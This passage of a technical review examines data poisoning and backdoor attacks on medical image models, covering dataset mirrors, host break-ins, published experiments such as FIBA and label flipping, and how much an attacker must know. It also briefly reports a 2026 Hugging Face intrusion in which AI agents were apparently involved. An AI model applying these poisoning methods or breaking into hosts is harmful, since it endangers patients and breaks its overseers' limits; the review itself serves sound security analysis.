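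A newer dataset, ThoughtMed-1M, draws on Radiopaedia, a reference site for radiology, and on Figure 1, the case-sharing service that the COVID-Net team also used. Its creators will not redistribute the original images, according to *A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition* (2026). They are also withholding the list of source addresses and the download program, even from journal editors and reviewers, while they discuss permissions with the two websites. For now, outsiders can't rebuild or check the dataset. If the creators release the addresses later, users will depend on the two websites in the same way.

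### Mirrors

A mirror is a copy of a dataset hosted by someone other than its publisher. Many mirrors of medical datasets are on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Anyone with an account on either site can upload a dataset.

In May 2024, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues counted 640 datasets on Kaggle and 27 on Hugging Face that were related to ISIC's competition datasets (*Copycats*, 2024). The Kaggle versions took up 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times the originals' 38 gigabytes. Some uploaders had cropped the images, and others had added outlines of the lesions. Several popular versions, with about 13,000 downloads, lacked the original source or licence information.

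Other medical datasets had the same problem. Kaggle had 350 datasets related to BraTS, a collection of brain tumour scans, and 24 related to INbreast, a set of mammograms. One INbreast uploader explained that the copy was a backup. Hugging Face had a copy of the chest X-ray dataset MIMIC-CXR with no documentation.

Some copies contained images that did not match their names. One of ten copies of PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian skin lesion dataset, included images from ISIC. Another dataset was titled "ACDC lung" but contained heart scans, probably because two unrelated datasets share the abbreviation ACDC. These look like honest mistakes, but they show that an uploader can put the wrong images under a familiar name and that the copy can stay online.

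Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues were studying documentation, and did not compare the copies with the originals image by image or search for poisoned data. Their counts therefore measure opportunities for tampering, but not how often it happens.

An attacker gains much more from a mirror than from an upload to the archive. A new upload can't change ISIC's 2019 training set, but anyone can download the whole set, alter 100 images, and upload the result to Kaggle under a similar name. They can also change any label or delete any image in their copy. None of this requires a reviewer's approval or a break-in, but the victim must still choose that copy from among hundreds.

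A user of a mirror therefore has to trust the publisher to have collected good images and the uploader to have copied them faithfully. The publisher's checks don't cover the copying. When six dermatology experts have confirmed a diagnosis, their work protects a user only if the uploader kept the label they confirmed.

The hosts give users some help in choosing a dataset, but this help concerns the dataset's description more than its contents. Kaggle computes a "usability" score and uses it to rank search results. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found problems even in datasets with a score of 100%, and the entry for a dataset's origin could be as vague as "uses internet sources". Hugging Face suggests a set of headings for each dataset's description page. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) analysed 7,433 of these pages and found that every suggested section was filled in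 for 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. An attacker can also fill in every section, so a full description does not show that the data are unaltered.

Hugging Face also keeps a public history of each dataset's files. A user can see whether a file has changed since it was uploaded, but not whether the first version matched the publisher's original. The history matters if someone other than the uploader gets into the account. The threat model in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of attack, in which someone uses false credentials or a trusted name to modify a dataset that people already use.

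For an ISIC competition set, the simplest precaution is to use ISIC's own download, which is free. A user who already has a mirror can compare its files with the official ones if the uploader didn't crop or resize the images. Copies of MIMIC-CXR are harder to check. According to *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), researchers have to complete a training course before they can get the original, and the agreement for a version in a simpler file format forbids them to share the data. People who use an unofficial copy to avoid such requirements have no original to compare it with.

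Sometimes a dataset's official source is no longer available. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) reports that the competition website no longer worked for 3% of the tasks it examined. A mirror may then be the only convenient source, and a user may have nothing to check it against.

Reputable derived datasets can be just as hard to trace. DermaMNIST is a version of HAM10000 that its makers shrank to 28 by 28 pixels for quick experiments. By November 2024, the papers on the collection it belongs to had 995 citations. Its makers released the images as a single array of numbers without file names, and Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh had to ask them for the names to match the images to the originals. A hash of the original would not match either, because resizing changes every file. A user would have great difficulty showing that a particular image came from Vienna or Queensland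 and was altered only by resizing.

Copying also spreads images from one dataset to another. *Dataset Collections* (2026) used perceptual hashes to compare public datasets of three-dimensional medical scans and found that many of them reuse one another's images. About 526,000 of the hashes are public, so others can look for overlaps. Users can check where a scan probably came from and which other datasets would be affected if it were poisoned. A match doesn't prove that the scan is unaltered, because the method treats images that look alike as the same.

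Copies of a dataset also aren't automatically updated when someone discovers a problem with the original. If ISIC withdrew a poisoned image, the image would remain in every mirror whose uploader didn't know about the withdrawal or ignored it. *In the Picture* (2025) proposes a continually updated review that links public medical datasets to later findings about them. The review would help users who know which dataset they have, but not those who can't identify it because their mirror doesn't name its source.

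### Break-ins at the host

A user who downloads a dataset from its official page still has to trust the server. An intruder with enough access could add, change, relabel or delete images there, and the altered files would appear to come from the publisher. If the files' hashes were on the same server, the intruder could replace those too. Someone who had kept an earlier download could detect the change by comparing the two copies, but a new user would have no earlier copy to compare.

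Carlini and colleagues suggest keeping public records of what a publisher has released, modelled on the logs that help browsers detect fraudulent website certificates. These records would make it hard for a publisher, or an intruder posing as one, to give different people different versions of a dataset unnoticed.

Hugging Face suffered a serious break-in in July 2026, and OpenAI later disclosed that its own AI models had been involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says the intruder gained access to some internal datasets but the company found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces". In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a report on how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, rather than on whether the hosted datasets were intact.

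Hugging Face's statement is weaker about the datasets than about its own software, which it says it "verified clean". This is understandable, because a company can compare its software with what it built, but it has no independent original for most of the datasets its users upload. The company also made the statement within days of detecting the intrusion, while it was still working out whether customers' data was affected.

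## What have poisoning experiments on medical images shown when the attacker could see and alter the training set?

Researchers with full control of a medical training set can nearly always plant a backdoor in a classifier. The poisoned model usually stays about as accurate as before on ordinary images. These experiments don't address how an attacker would get images into an archive. Most of them also alter between 3% and 40% of the training data, whereas the attacker in the running example controls 0.33%.

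### Black pixels on chest X-rays

In one of the early experiments, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (*Explainability Matters*, 2021) used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with labels for 14 diseases. In 40% of the training images, they blackened a square of between one pixel and four by four pixels. They also changed those images' labels so that only the attacker's chosen disease was marked as present. They then trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on the altered set.

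An attack succeeded if the model gave the chosen disease a probability of at least 0.6 for an X-ray that contained the trigger and came from a patient who didn't have the disease. A stricter version required 0.9. The success rate was close to 100% for every size of square trigger. The researchers measured performance on clean images with AUROC, a score where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The model with a three-by-three trigger scored 0.851, compared with 0.846 in a control run on clean data.

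The success rates are best cases, taken from whichever pass through the training data most favoured the attacker. By the same measure, the control run "succeeded" 57% of the time at the lower threshold and 27% at the stricter one. A real attacker can't choose when the victim stops training. With a three-by-three square in the centre of the image, the success rate on the least favourable pass was still 99% at the lower threshold, but 67% at the stricter one. Smaller squares had lower success rates on their least favourable pass.

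Nwadike and colleagues assume that the attacker can access the dataset before training but takes no part in training. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's settings or how long training will last, but does need extensive write access. At a rate of 40%, the lowest for which the paper reports results, the attacker in the running example would need to alter 12,000 of the hospital's 30,000 images.

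*Poisoned Lung* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, also used the NIH X-rays and tested three triggers: a patch of pixels, a smooth warp and a change to the image's frequencies. It ran control tests to check whether each backdoor responds only to its own trigger, and it too found that overall performance stayed high.

### FIBA: a trigger spread across the whole image

*FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a trigger that is much harder to notice than a black square. It uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. Low-frequency waves carry broad changes in brightness and colour, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail. The phases hold most of the information about where shapes and edges lie, so an attacker can change the amplitudes slightly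 and a mole will still look like the same mole.

The method takes a medical image x and a trigger image t, which is an unrelated everyday photograph. It computes the amplitudes of both, A(x) and A(t), and the phases of x. Inside a window of low frequencies, it replaces A(x) with

(1 − α) A(x) + α A(t).

A(x) does not change outside the window. The method then combines the new amplitudes with the original phases and transforms the result back into an image. For skin images, Feng and colleagues set α to 0.15, so 15% of the low-frequency amplitude came from the photograph.

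They tested this attack on ISIC-2019, the competition set of 25,331 skin images, with a ResNet-50 network. They poisoned 10% of the training images and relabelled them as actinic keratosis, a rough patch of sun-damaged skin that can become cancerous. The attack success rate was 99.5%, and accuracy on clean images was 85.4%, compared with 86.2% for an unpoisoned model. The attack worked equally well when the target label was an ordinary mole. This version matters most to patients, because the model would then classify a melanoma with the trigger as harmless.

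However, a plain white patch in the style of BadNets succeeded slightly more often on the same images, at 99.9%. FIBA's advantage on skin classification is therefore in how the images look and in evading some defences, not in its success rate.

The model trained with FIBA also learned to respond to the frequencies of photographs other than the trigger, and these set off the backdoor 83% of the time. Feng and colleagues reduced this to 7% by training the model on a further 10% of images as decoys, which they blended with other photographs but left correctly labeled. This method doubles the number of altered images and fixes the mix of clean, poisoned and decoy images in each training batch. A contributor to an archive could upload decoys but couldn't control the batches, so the proportions would hold only on average.

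FIBA's more original result is in segmentation, where a model marks the pixels that belong to an organ or a tumour. Feng and colleagues used 210 CT cases from KiTS-19, a kidney tumour dataset, and poisoned 30% of the training data so that the model would mark tumour as healthy kidney. In triggered scans, the model mislabelled 71% of tumour pixels this way, compared with 59% for the white patch and 22% for a method that warps the image. Warping moves the tissue, so the pixel labels no longer match it, whereas FIBA leaves the shapes in place. On clean scans, the overlap between the predicted and true tumour was 54.5%, close to the unpoisoned model's 56.2%.

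The method did poorly on a third task, which was to find artefacts such as glare in endoscopy videos. With 20% of the data poisoned, it succeeded in 17% of cases, and none of the other attacks did better. Few researchers seem to have followed up the segmentation result. *StealthMark* (2026), which uses a backdoor as a hidden ownership mark in segmentation models, describes the area as "rarely explored".

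Feng and colleagues consider cases where a hospital gives patient data to an outside company for training, or where several hospitals train a model jointly. They do not discuss a stranger who contributes to a public archive.

### Successors that move away from the dataset

Some later attacks insert the trigger at other stages. In *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, Yang, Chen and colleagues put it into a CT scanner's raw measurements, before a computer turns them into a picture. Triggers made for finished pictures tend to leave visible noise when inserted at this stage. On chest scans of 104 patients with COVID-19 and 56 without, their attack had a success rate of 98.4% and a clean accuracy of 99.2%.

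They don't state a poisoning rate. They also split the data at random by image, apparently without keeping each patient's images together. If so, the same patients may appear in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the model's measured accuracy. The attack requires much more than access to the scanner or the data in transit, though Yang and colleagues argue that such access is enough. Their method computes the trigger from a model already trained for the same diagnosis, and the victim must then train on poisoned data.

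In *BAPLe*, Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) attacked medical foundation models, which are large models already trained on many pairs of images and text. A hospital can adapt such a model by prompt learning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only a short string of numbers placed before each class name. Hanif and colleagues trained this string and the trigger together, on 32 images per class. On one set of colon tissue images, poisoning 8 of 288 images gave the attack a success rate above 90%. They give the poisoning rate as 5%, but 8 out of 288 is 2.8%.

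Poisoning usually didn't reduce accuracy much, but one model, MedCLIP, fell from 58.5% to 47.2% accuracy on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a drop that a hospital would probably notice.

The attacker in this experiment runs the training, although a contributor to an archive might well manage to poison eight images. Hanif and colleagues imagine a dishonest company that receives a hospital's images and returns a poisoned prompt. In the same paper, they tested FIBA on the 288 tissue images by retraining a whole model, and the attack succeeded only 37% of the time. Its near-perfect result on ISIC-2019 therefore doesn't carry over to every dataset and model.

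Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested in *BAPLe++* whether a poisoned prompt still works when moved to a different medical model. Sometimes it did, depending on the dataset and the model it came from. In one scenario, the victim downloads a ready-made prompt from a public site, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's training images.

### Pen marks that were already in the archive

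In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) used a trigger already present in some ISIC photographs, the pen marks that doctors sometimes draw on the skin next to a lesion. They collected 335 images with pen marks, 294 benign and 41 malignant, and labelled them all malignant. They then assembled a balanced set of 3,350 images per class and trained a ResNet-50 on it. The model classified 96% of the pen-marked test images as malignant, and its test accuracy was 95%.

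The attack required 294 false labels, or 4.4% of the set, and no changes to the images, so an annotator could in principle carry it out. It causes false alarms rather than missed cancers. To teach a model that pen marks mean "benign", an attacker would want to mislabel pen-marked melanomas, but the researchers found only 41 malignant images with marks.

The paper also reports no comparison model trained on the correct labels, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the false ones. The poisoned model classified even a blank white image as malignant with full confidence, which suggests that it tended to give that answer anyway.

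The brain experiments used slices of MRI scans with and without a tumour. The background of these scans is completely black, and Nikulins and colleagues raised the value of every black pixel from 0 to 1, a change invisible to people. With 10% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked on all the triggered test images in three kinds of network. Another trigger, which shifted pixels along a fixed random pattern, worked 96% of the time.

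The black-pixel trigger looks fragile outside the laboratory. Many training programs rescale the brightness of each image. Nikulins and colleagues left this step out because they warn it can turn the altered pixels back to zero. They conclude that "as little as 10%" is enough, but they tried only that figure, and for the pen marks it means 10% of the malignant class, or 5% of all the images.

### Whether explanation maps reveal a backdoor

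An explanation map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. If the colour falls on a pen mark and not on the mole, a doctor has reason to doubt the answer. These maps seem to reveal small, local triggers. Nwadike and colleagues show an X-ray where the colour moved from the lungs to the black square after they added the square. All three mapping methods that Nikulins and colleagues tried highlighted the pen marks.

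Triggers that cover a wide area are harder to find. On the brain scans with altered backgrounds, the simplest method, a saliency map, showed that the model relied on the background. The other two methods highlighted the brain itself, so a user who chose either would have seen nothing odd. FIBA changes the whole image slightly, and Feng and colleagues found that the poisoned model's maps resembled those of a clean model.

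An attacker can also target a model's explanation of its answer. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes backdoors in PIP-Net, a network that explains its answers by pointing to typical parts of images. The researchers placed one of four triggers in a random corner of skin images from ISIC and of bone X-rays. About 85% of triggered images changed the model's answer. One version of the attack kept the explanation looking normal, and another made it point to something irrelevant.

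Researchers have also used backdoors to test explanation methods. *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, a study of COVID-19 X-rays, planted triggers and scored each method by how well it found them. Triggers are useful for this because the researcher knows exactly where they are.

In most of these examples, the saliency map revealed the backdoor only on an image that contained the trigger. The one exception was an untouched scan of a real tumour, on which Nikulins and colleagues saw the map highlight part of the black background, as if the model's output depended on whether the trigger was there. A developer with only clean test images would have to notice a hint like this to find the backdoor from saliency maps.

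### Nightshade on the 2020 ISIC set

*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) is nominally the closest example of an attack on a public skin archive. Gerhart and Iyangar applied Nightshade, a tool that makes images harmful to train on, to images from ISIC's 2020 competition set and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Their bar charts show lower precision and recall for the poisoned model.

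Gerhart and Iyangar do not state how many images they poisoned, what share of the training set these made up, or whether the poisoned images kept their true labels. They say they analysed the attack success rate but give no figure for it. Without a poisoning rate, readers can't tell from the experiment whether 100 poisoned images would do any damage.

One of the five classes is squamous cell carcinoma, but melanoma is the only cancer in the 2020 training set as its creators describe it, so some of the images probably came from elsewhere in the archive.

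Gerhart and Iyangar report that one defence reduced the success of attacks by 58% and that another blocked 72% of adversarial inputs. These figures appear to refer mainly to adversarial examples, a different threat, so they provide little evidence about poisoning.

Nightshade is an odd tool for this test because its makers designed it to attack image generators, which learn from captioned pictures and then draw what a user asks for. It breaks the link between a word and a kind of picture, so that, in Gerhart and Iyangar's example, a user who requests a cow gets a handbag. It computes its changes from the way a generator represents images. A skin classifier has no prompts, only a fixed list of diagnoses, and a ResNet-50 may represent images quite differently. A weak result would therefore be little evidence of how well classifiers resist poisoning, and a strong one might only mean that the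 researchers had altered a great many images.

### False labels for one group of patients

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (*Hidden in Plain Sight*, 2024) tested an attack that requires access only to the labels and uses no trigger. They used 26,684 chest X-rays from a pneumonia competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. For one group of patients at a time, defined by sex, age or both, they changed between 5% and 100% of the "pneumonia" labels to "no finding". They then trained a DenseNet-121 and counted how many pneumonia cases it missed in each group.

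The model missed more cases in the group under attack, while its overall performance did not change significantly. Among the age groups with enough patients to judge, those under 20 were the most vulnerable and those aged 40 to 60 the least. This order held in two other networks. Women were more vulnerable than men in DenseNet-121 but less vulnerable in the other two, so the difference between the sexes may depend more on the network than on the patients.

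The bias mostly carried over to two other hospital collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, but not for patients under 20, who make up less than 1% of each.

These percentages count only one group's positive cases, so they aren't poisoning rates as defined earlier. The under-20s supplied 1,071 of about 18,500 training images, so even an attack on all their pneumonia labels changed less than 6% of the training set. But changing a small share of those labels had little effect. Before the attack, the model missed a smaller share of pneumonia cases among the under-20s than among patients overall. This was still true when half of their pneumonia labels were changed, and the model missed a larger share only at 75%. The differences at 50% and 75% were not statistically significant.

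The attack that Kulkarni and colleagues call "undetectable" is hidden only in overall scores. A hospital could detect the rise in missed cases by measuring them separately for each age group on correctly labelled X-rays, but correct labels are hard to get. The researchers also poisoned the validation set, which developers use to check a model during training. If a hospital took all its test cases from the same poisoned source, it would be checking the model against the attacker's labels.

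An uploader to the ISIC Archive couldn't repeat this experiment, but could add new images of melanomas labeled "benign". Correctly labeled images from similar patients would counteract them, so the attack would probably be easiest against a group with very few images in the archive, such as people with melanoma on dark skin.

### The access these experiments assumed

The table collects the main results. The figure in brackets under "Clean performance" is for an unpoisoned model.

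| Experiment | Data and model | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Clean performance | Access assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nwadike and colleagues, 3 × 3 pixels | NIH chest X-rays, DenseNet-121 | 40% | 99.8% at the stricter threshold, best pass | AUROC 0.851 (0.846) | Training images and labels |
| Feng and colleagues, skin | ISIC-2019, ResNet-50 | 10%, plus 10% decoys | 99.5% | 85.4% (86.2%) | Training set and the mix in each batch |
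| Feng and colleagues, kidney | KiTS-19 CT, ResUnet and DenseUnet | 30%, plus decoys | 71.4% of tumour pixels | Tumour overlap 54.5% (56.2%) | As above |
| Hanif and colleagues | COVID-19 chest X-rays, BioMedCLIP | 5%, as stated | 100% | 84.1% (84.3%) | Attacker runs the prompt training |
| Yang and colleagues | COVID-19 CT, VGG | Not stated | 98.4% | 99.2% (99.8%) | Scanner or data in transit, and a trained model |
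| Nikulins and colleagues, pen marks | ISIC, ResNet-50 | 5% (10% of one class) | 96% | 95% (none given) | Labels, and choice of images |
| Nikulins and colleagues, black pixels | Brain MRI, ResNet-50 | 10% | 100% | 100% (none given) | Training images and labels |
| Nikulins and colleagues, shifted pixels | Brain MRI, ResNet-50 | 10% | 96% | 97% (none given) | Training images and labels |
| Gerhart and Iyangar | ISIC 2020, ResNet-50 | Not stated | Not stated | Shown only in charts | Training data |
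| Kulkarni and colleagues | Pneumonia X-rays, DenseNet-121 | 5% to 100% of one group's positive labels | No trigger; more missed cases in the group | No significant overall change | Labels |

In nearly every row, the researchers had the whole training set and altered images or labels already in it. Nwadike and colleagues describe an attacker who "inserts" images, but in the experiment they added triggers to existing ones. No row covers a contributor who can add a few images to a large collection but change nothing else. Hanif and colleagues come closest in the number of images, but their attacker also controls the training.

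The backdoor attacks also depend on wrong labels. FIBA's poisoned images may look natural, but in the ISIC test many of them showed a mole or a melanoma labeled as actinic keratosis. If each model trained on two thirds of the set, as threefold cross-validation implies, its training data included about 1,700 poisoned images. Reviewers like those of ISIC's 2020 set might have caught many of the mislabeled images without noticing the trigger, and their check of pathology reports would have exposed the false "malignant" labels on the pen-marked images.

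None of the researchers reports putting poisoned images through an archive's review, or through an imitation of one. To judge stealth, Feng and colleagues show original and poisoned images side by side, and Yang and colleagues compute image similarity scores. Neither method shows whether a dermatologist who can see the diagnosis would accept the image. A simple test would be to mix poisoned images into a batch of ordinary ones and ask the reviewers to check the batch as they normally would.

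## Which attacks need to know the training data, and why?

An attacker needs the victim's training data only to predict what the victim's model will learn. Attacks that pair a fixed trigger with wrong labels don't need that prediction, so they need almost no data. Attacks that make small changes to correctly labelled images need a trained network, usually one that resembles the victim's. Attacks that search for the most damaging images to poison depend on the data most.

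### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Researchers write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker chooses the poisoned images P to minimise

A(w\*(P)), where w\*(P) is the w that minimises loss(D ∪ P, w).

As before, D is the set of honest training images and w is the model's weights. The inner problem is the victim's training, which finds the weights w\*(P) that best fit the honest images D and the poisoned images P together. A is the attacker's loss, which falls as the model gets closer to doing what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants the hospital's classifier to label one patient's melanoma benign, A measures how far the model's output for that photograph is from "benign". For a backdoor, A averages that distance over images with the trigger. In the running example, P can hold at most 100 images, and a clean-label attack also limits how much each one may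 change.

D appears only in the inner problem, but it affects the answer because the trained weights depend on it. Suppose the model is just the average of its training data. There are 900 honest numbers that average 0, and an attacker can add 100 more. To raise the overall average to 1, the added numbers must average 10. If the honest numbers actually average −1, the same poison raises the overall average only to 0.1. This attacker needs to know the count and average of the honest numbers, but not the numbers themselves. Nobody has a summary this short for a neural network, so an exact solution requires all of D.

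In practice, even an attacker who knows all of D can't calculate exactly how to improve a poisoned image for a modern image network. The attacker would have to work out how a small change to the image would alter the trained weights, which Lu and colleagues identify as the hard step. Some simple models allow an exact calculation, but with a deep network the attacker would have to trace the effect through the whole of training. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues call that intractable in *Witches' Brew* (2020).

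The MetaPoison attack (2020) gets around this by following only a few training steps at a time, for 24 networks at different stages of training. Those steps use clean images as well as poisoned ones, so the attacker still needs D or a stand-in for it. Geiping and colleagues calculated that preparing the poison takes as much computing as 8,893 passes through the training data, compared with the 40 passes used to train their victim models.

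Practical attacks replace the inner problem with something easier, and the replacement determines what the attacker must know.

### Four levels of knowledge

Common labels for an attacker's knowledge mix up the data and the model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, describe a "white-box" attacker who knows the clean training data, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. Their "black-box" attacker knows none of these but can get a substitute dataset with a similar distribution. The FAIL framework of Suciu and colleagues keeps four things apart: the features, the algorithm, the instances (the training examples) and the attacker's leverage, meaning which features they can modify. For knowledge of D alone, four levels are enough:

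- **Full:** the attacker has every image and label in D.
- **Partial:** the attacker has some of D, such as the 25,000 public images in the hospital's set.
- **Surrogate:** the attacker has other images of the same kind and uses them in place of D. These are called surrogate data.
- **None:** the attacker has only the images they intend to poison.

An attacker can know more about the model than about the training data. For example, if the hospital starts from a well-known public network, an attacker can learn a lot about its model without learning anything about its 5,000 private images.

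*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) compares two of these levels in language models. The attacker publishes a model with a backdoor in its weights, and the victim downloads it and trains it further on a task. Under "full data knowledge", the attacker has the victim's dataset for that task. Under "domain shift", the attacker has only a dataset for a similar task from a different source.

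The victim's model classified sentences as positive or negative, and the triggers were rare strings such as "cf". A simple attack worked on every triggered sentence when the attacker had the victim's own data, or used Yelp or Amazon reviews as surrogate data. With IMDb film reviews it worked only 14.5% of the time, even though the victim's data were also film reviews. A second method, which penalises changes that the victim's later training would tend to undo, succeeded at least 99.8% of the time with all three surrogates. So the effect of using surrogate data depended heavily on the attack method, and data on a similar subject were not always a good surrogate. The figures themselves don't apply to image archives, because Kurita and colleagues altered a text model's weights and not the victim's training data.

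### Wrong labels and fixed triggers

The least demanding attacks don't involve solving the two-level problem. One example is a BadNets-style backdoor, which uses a fixed trigger and wrong labels. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, point out that this attack requires no knowledge of the classifier or of how the victim trains it. The trigger can also come from outside the dataset, like the everyday photograph that FIBA blends into skin images.

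An attacker who knows more can make the attack harder to notice. Xiang and colleagues describe an attacker who repeats the victim's training with several candidate patterns, then keeps the faintest one that works without lowering accuracy on clean images. To do this, the attacker needs the training data or a good substitute.

Causing an error on a single image can be just as simple. The attacker adds the target photograph to the training set with the label "benign", and the model learns the false label. The attacker needs the photograph and control over its label, but none of the victim's other images.

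Knowing everything seems to help an attacker only a little in causing general damage. When Müller and colleagues tested tiny networks, the fully informed attack and random wrong labels led to the same accuracy on four of the seven datasets, and the largest difference was five percentage points. Lu and colleagues consider attacks weak if they use only the training data, without the model or the training procedure, and say that such attacks often fail against deep networks. An attack that is easy to prepare may therefore do little harm.

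### Feature collision

A clean-label attacker can't use a false diagnosis. Instead, the attacker can make an image that looks like a harmless mole to a dermatologist but resembles the target melanoma to the network. This is the idea behind feature collision, which Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced. The poisoned image p is the x that minimises

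‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

Here t is the target, the photograph the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and b is the base, an ordinary image from the class the attacker wants the model to assign to t. The function f is the feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers just before the final layer. The first term is small when the network represents x and t in nearly the same way. The second is small when x looks like b, and β sets the balance between the two.

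D doesn't appear in this formula. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker hasn't seen the training data but knows the network and its weights. They consider this reasonable because many developers use the same public networks as feature extractors. The method suits a victim who keeps f fixed and trains only the final layer, which separates the classes with a boundary between their features. The poisoned image has features close to the target's and is labeled "benign", so training moves the boundary to put the poisoned image on the benign side, and the target usually ends up there too.

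To test this, Shafahi and colleagues trained the final layer of a public network on 900 photographs of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times with different targets, and the attack worked every time. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

Such a perfect score shouldn't be expected in general. The final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. If a hospital trained the same layer on 30,000 images, it might not be able to fit every image. Unpoisoned melanoma images with features close to the target's could then keep the boundary where it was, and an attacker who hasn't seen D can't tell how many of them there are.

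The method works less well when the victim trains every layer, because f then changes during training in a way that depends on D. Shafahi and colleagues found that the early layers adjusted until the poisoned image was back among the images of its own class, and the final boundary barely moved. When they used 50 poisoned images that also contained a faint copy of the target, the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time. Geiping and colleagues tested the feature-collision objective on networks trained from random weights. It succeeded in 52.5% of runs on a small six-layer network and 1.25% on an 18-layer ResNet, but the ResNet test allowed smaller changes to the pixels.

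An attacker who doesn't know which feature extractor the victim uses has a similar difficulty. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses it by preparing several poisoned images against several networks at once. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), these images act as the corners of a shape that encloses the target's features. If the victim's model assigns the whole interior to the corners' class, it misclassifies the target even when no poisoned image closely matches the target.

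### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues designed gradient matching for victims who train the whole network from scratch. A gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and each training step uses it to decide which way to move the weights. Let g_t(w) be the gradient that would teach the model to call the target benign, and g_P(w) the gradient from the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker alters the poisoned images to minimise

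1 − cos(g_t(w), g_P(w)).

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If they point the same way, a training step that fits the poisoned images also moves the model towards the false answer for the target, even though the target isn't in the training set.

The training data affect this calculation through w, the weights of an already trained model. The attacker holds these weights fixed and changes only the poisoned images. Geiping and colleagues therefore say that the attacker doesn't need precise knowledge of the full training set. However, the attacker matches the gradients at one set of weights, while the victim's model starts from different weights and passes through many others during training. The theoretical argument for the attack assumes that the gradients stay aligned for almost all of that training. In the poisoned training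 run that Geiping and colleagues plotted, the alignment stayed positive, while in clean training it turned negative.

They tried the attack on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs. They altered 0.05% of the images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. A newly trained ResNet-18 then misclassified the target as intended 80% of the time, though they ran only ten test cases. They prepared the poison using a downloaded public model, without training an ImageNet classifier of their own.

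This is weaker evidence about an uninformed attacker than it may seem, because the public model had learned from ImageNet, the dataset the victim used. The attacker benefited from the data without having to process all of it. The same is true of a test against Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design, because the attacker's model had again learned from the full ImageNet set. The attack changed the service's top answer in one of five runs, changing pixel values by up to 32. Neither test shows how well the attack works when the attacker's model has learned from different images.

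In the hospital's case, an attacker could train a model on the 25,000 public images, which make up five sixths of D. If the hospital published its own trained model, the attacker could use that model and wouldn't need the private images.

An attack can use more of the training data and still succeed less often. On a benchmark of small everyday pictures, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of runs against an 18-layer ResNet, while MetaPoison, which follows the two-level problem more closely, succeeded in 42.5%.

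### Choosing the most influential images

An attacker limited to 100 images wants each one to have as much effect as possible. Müller and colleagues describe an early attack that uses a separate validation set to estimate how much damage each candidate image would do if its label were changed, then selects the most damaging ones. They also mention influence functions, which estimate a training image's effect on the model's loss without retraining the model.

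This kind of selection depends on D because a false label does the most damage where few correctly labelled images counteract it, as with a rare lesion. An attacker who adds new images to an archive must also consider how many correctly labelled images of each kind of lesion D contains when choosing which kinds to submit.

Suciu and colleagues' StingRay attack uses the attacker's dataset to train a stand-in for the victim's classifier, find base examples that are already close to the target, and discard poisoned examples that would visibly harm the model's overall performance. They warn that an attacker with incomplete data may exploit gaps that don't exist in the victim's dataset, and so overestimate how well the attack will work. For example, the public archive might contain no melanoma like the target, while the hospital's private images contain a dozen.

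### Whether to assume full knowledge

One reason to assume a fully informed attacker is that anyone can read a public dataset, and developers often name the datasets they used. Another is that security shouldn't depend on secrecy, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows how it works. Kurita and colleagues cite him when they call it poor practice to rely on secrecy for defence. They add that tests with full knowledge show the upper bound of an attack's performance. A hospital that can withstand a fully informed attacker is still protected if its list of training images leaks.

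Assuming that the attacker knows the training set D describes a worst case; it doesn't predict what a real attacker will know. Even if every source is public, the attacker can't see how the hospital builds D from them. The hospital decides which archives to combine and in what proportions. It may drop duplicates, blurred photographs or rare diagnoses, and it crops and resizes the rest. It also sets some images aside for testing. If it holds out a random 20%, about 20 of the attacker's 100 images will never reach the training set. The attacker also can't see the hospital's private images.

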